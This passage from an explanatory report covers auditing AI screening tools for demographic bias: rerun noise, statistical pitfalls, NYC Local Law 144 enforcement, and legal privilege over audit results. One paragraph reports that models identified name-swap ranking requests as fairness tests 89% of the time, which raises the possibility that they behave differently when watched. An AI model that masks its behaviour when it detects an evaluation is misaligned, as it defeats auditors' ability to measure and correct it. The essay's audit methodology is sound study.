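If k of a candidate's eight versions reach the cutoff, k(8 − k)/28 of the possible pairs of versions get different decisions. If six reach it, that is 43% of pairs. At a cutoff score of 6, the average share was 5.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 2.9% for the other judge when they read the résumé itself, and 8.8% and 10.2% when they read only the assessing sentence. GPT-4o-mini gave no group significantly better scores when it read only that sentence. A group audit of those scores would therefore have passed the sentence-only process, even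 though its decisions were less stable.

The reruns suggest that much of the instability isn't specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases in which a new name caused an unusually large change in the tone of the assessment, rerunning the model with the old name had caused one too. This comparison covers only the wording of the summaries, so it doesn't show how much of the judges' inconsistency was random. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that an employer can run each application twice under the same name and send the unstable ones to a person. This would catch about three quarters of the cases most sensitive to names, without anyone recording the applicants' race or sex.

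Some audits use a fixed allowance for noise. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports that demographic changes altered 2.2% of decisions on average across 11 models, below a noise baseline of 5%. How reassuring this is depends on the baseline. If these models gave different decisions on identical input only 1% of the time, 2.2% would be more than double the noise.

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake they made that other auditors could easily make. They gave models the same profile under names from six groups, then compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores with the gap between two repeat runs. The first gap was 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, further apart than two random numbers. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and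 lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the supposed bias was an artefact of comparing six scores with two.

They now compare the spread in scores across six names with the spread expected from random variation alone over six runs, estimated from two or three repeats of each request. They also shuffle the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled data show differences between group averages as large as the real ones. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt had consistent group differences, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in each, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The repeat runs matter for interpreting results like those of Anthropic's Haiku model. Replacing a White man's name changed up to 21% of its hiring decisions, but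 its scores varied no more across the six names than random variation would explain.

An audit also has to be able to detect any bias that exists. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked this by planting disparities of known size in their data. When they planted a difference of 0.50 ranking positions, they recovered 0.48, but they could not reliably detect the smallest planted differences. In 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, loans and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The gap in callbacks for Black applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a position, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race.

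Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank applications that differed only in the name, then asked what the request was for. The models also identified it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They ranked all these applications equally, but did the same for applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Employers can make a test harder to recognise by swapping names in real applications of varied quality and submitting them through the normal system.

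Together, these audits are evidence against a large average preference for White names in recent models, but they are much less reassuring about the models' consistency. An applicant rejected on one run who would have passed on the next may have no discrimination claim, but the employer still has a screening tool that decides partly at random.

### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires far less. Employers that use covered software must publish a summary of their annual audit. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. Employers must report ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

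The law covers employment, not credit, but applying it to the hypothetical lender would give a ratio of 0.96. That figure would show nothing about part-time women or how the program treats unpaid leave.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year searching for the published audits and found 116, from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They criticise the audits for missing demographic data, unclear pooling of records and measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools.

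Missing data can change an audit's result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.9. Another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and 30 of them advanced. If they were all women, the true rate for women would be 75 of 200, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

For software that scores candidates, the law uses the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish a respectable figure and still exclude most of one group. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the ratio of the lower-scoring group's share to the other group's is 0.85 above the median but only 0.66 in the top 5%.

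Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found 17 possible problems at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

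Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if its output is the only factor in the decision, is the most important one, or can override the others. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score alongside other factors may not need an audit, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

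The department agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told businesses in a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement would probably increase the number of published ratios without making them more informative.

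### Disclosure and privilege

The detail that makes an internal audit useful could also help someone suing the company. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand documents relevant to the dispute. A claimant's lawyer would ask early on for a list of 22 people whom a program wrongly rejected.

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court extended this to communications with ordinary employees but held that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. The lender could keep its lawyer's memo about the audit secret, but not the loan applications, which a claimant's expert could use.

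A second protection, for work product, covers material a party prepares because it expects litigation. A judge can still order disclosure of the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

A routine audit meant to improve a model doesn't fit well under attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, because its purpose is business rather than legal advice or litigation. Companies often have a lawyer commission the audit for this reason, but adding a lawyer's name to an engineering report isn't enough to protect it. Courts have mostly been unwilling to create a separate privilege for honest self-criticism. In University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC (1990), the Supreme Court refused to protect confidential peer reviews from disclosure in a discrimination case about tenure.

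The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives lenders an unusual privilege for the results of self-tests if they correct any likely violation they find. The privilege covers only tests that generate information a lender couldn't get from its existing files, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. It wouldn't cover the group gaps in the worked example, because the auditor calculated them from past applications. There is a stronger argument for protecting the results of rerunning altered applications, though a court might reject it.

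A company can also lose its protection by relying on the audit in court. If it says it tested its software and found no bias, it will have trouble withholding the rest of the results.

All this supports an argument for measuring less. A written finding proves that the company knew about the problem. If the company then does nothing, a claimant can present the finding as evidence of intent or reckless indifference, which can lead to punitive damages under Title VII. A company that never measured has no such document. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers have gone further and avoided automated hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Their applicants are not necessarily better off, since recruiters can be biased too and nobody can rerun a recruiter's decisions.

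The argument is weaker than it looks. Disparate-impact liability doesn't depend on what a company knew, and a claimant's expert can calculate group gaps from the company's records even if the company never has. Not knowing about the gaps mainly prevents the company from finding their cause. If the lender receives 20,000 applications a year and doesn't repair its program, it will wrongly reject about 440 more people annually. The Supreme Court also held in Kolstad v. American Dental Association (1999) that an employer's good-faith efforts to obey Title VII can protect it from punitive damages for its managers' discrimination.

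The argument does have force when a company wants to investigate but has no budget or authority to make repairs. It would then create evidence against itself without helping anyone, so before the audit starts, it should decide who will fix any problems it finds.

The repair can also be unlawful. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Ricci was an employment case, but the lender's lawyers would probably advise similar caution. Adding nine points to every part-time woman's score would treat applicants differently because of their sex. A change to how the program counts unpaid leave would apply to everyone,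 and two of the 22 people it would help are men.
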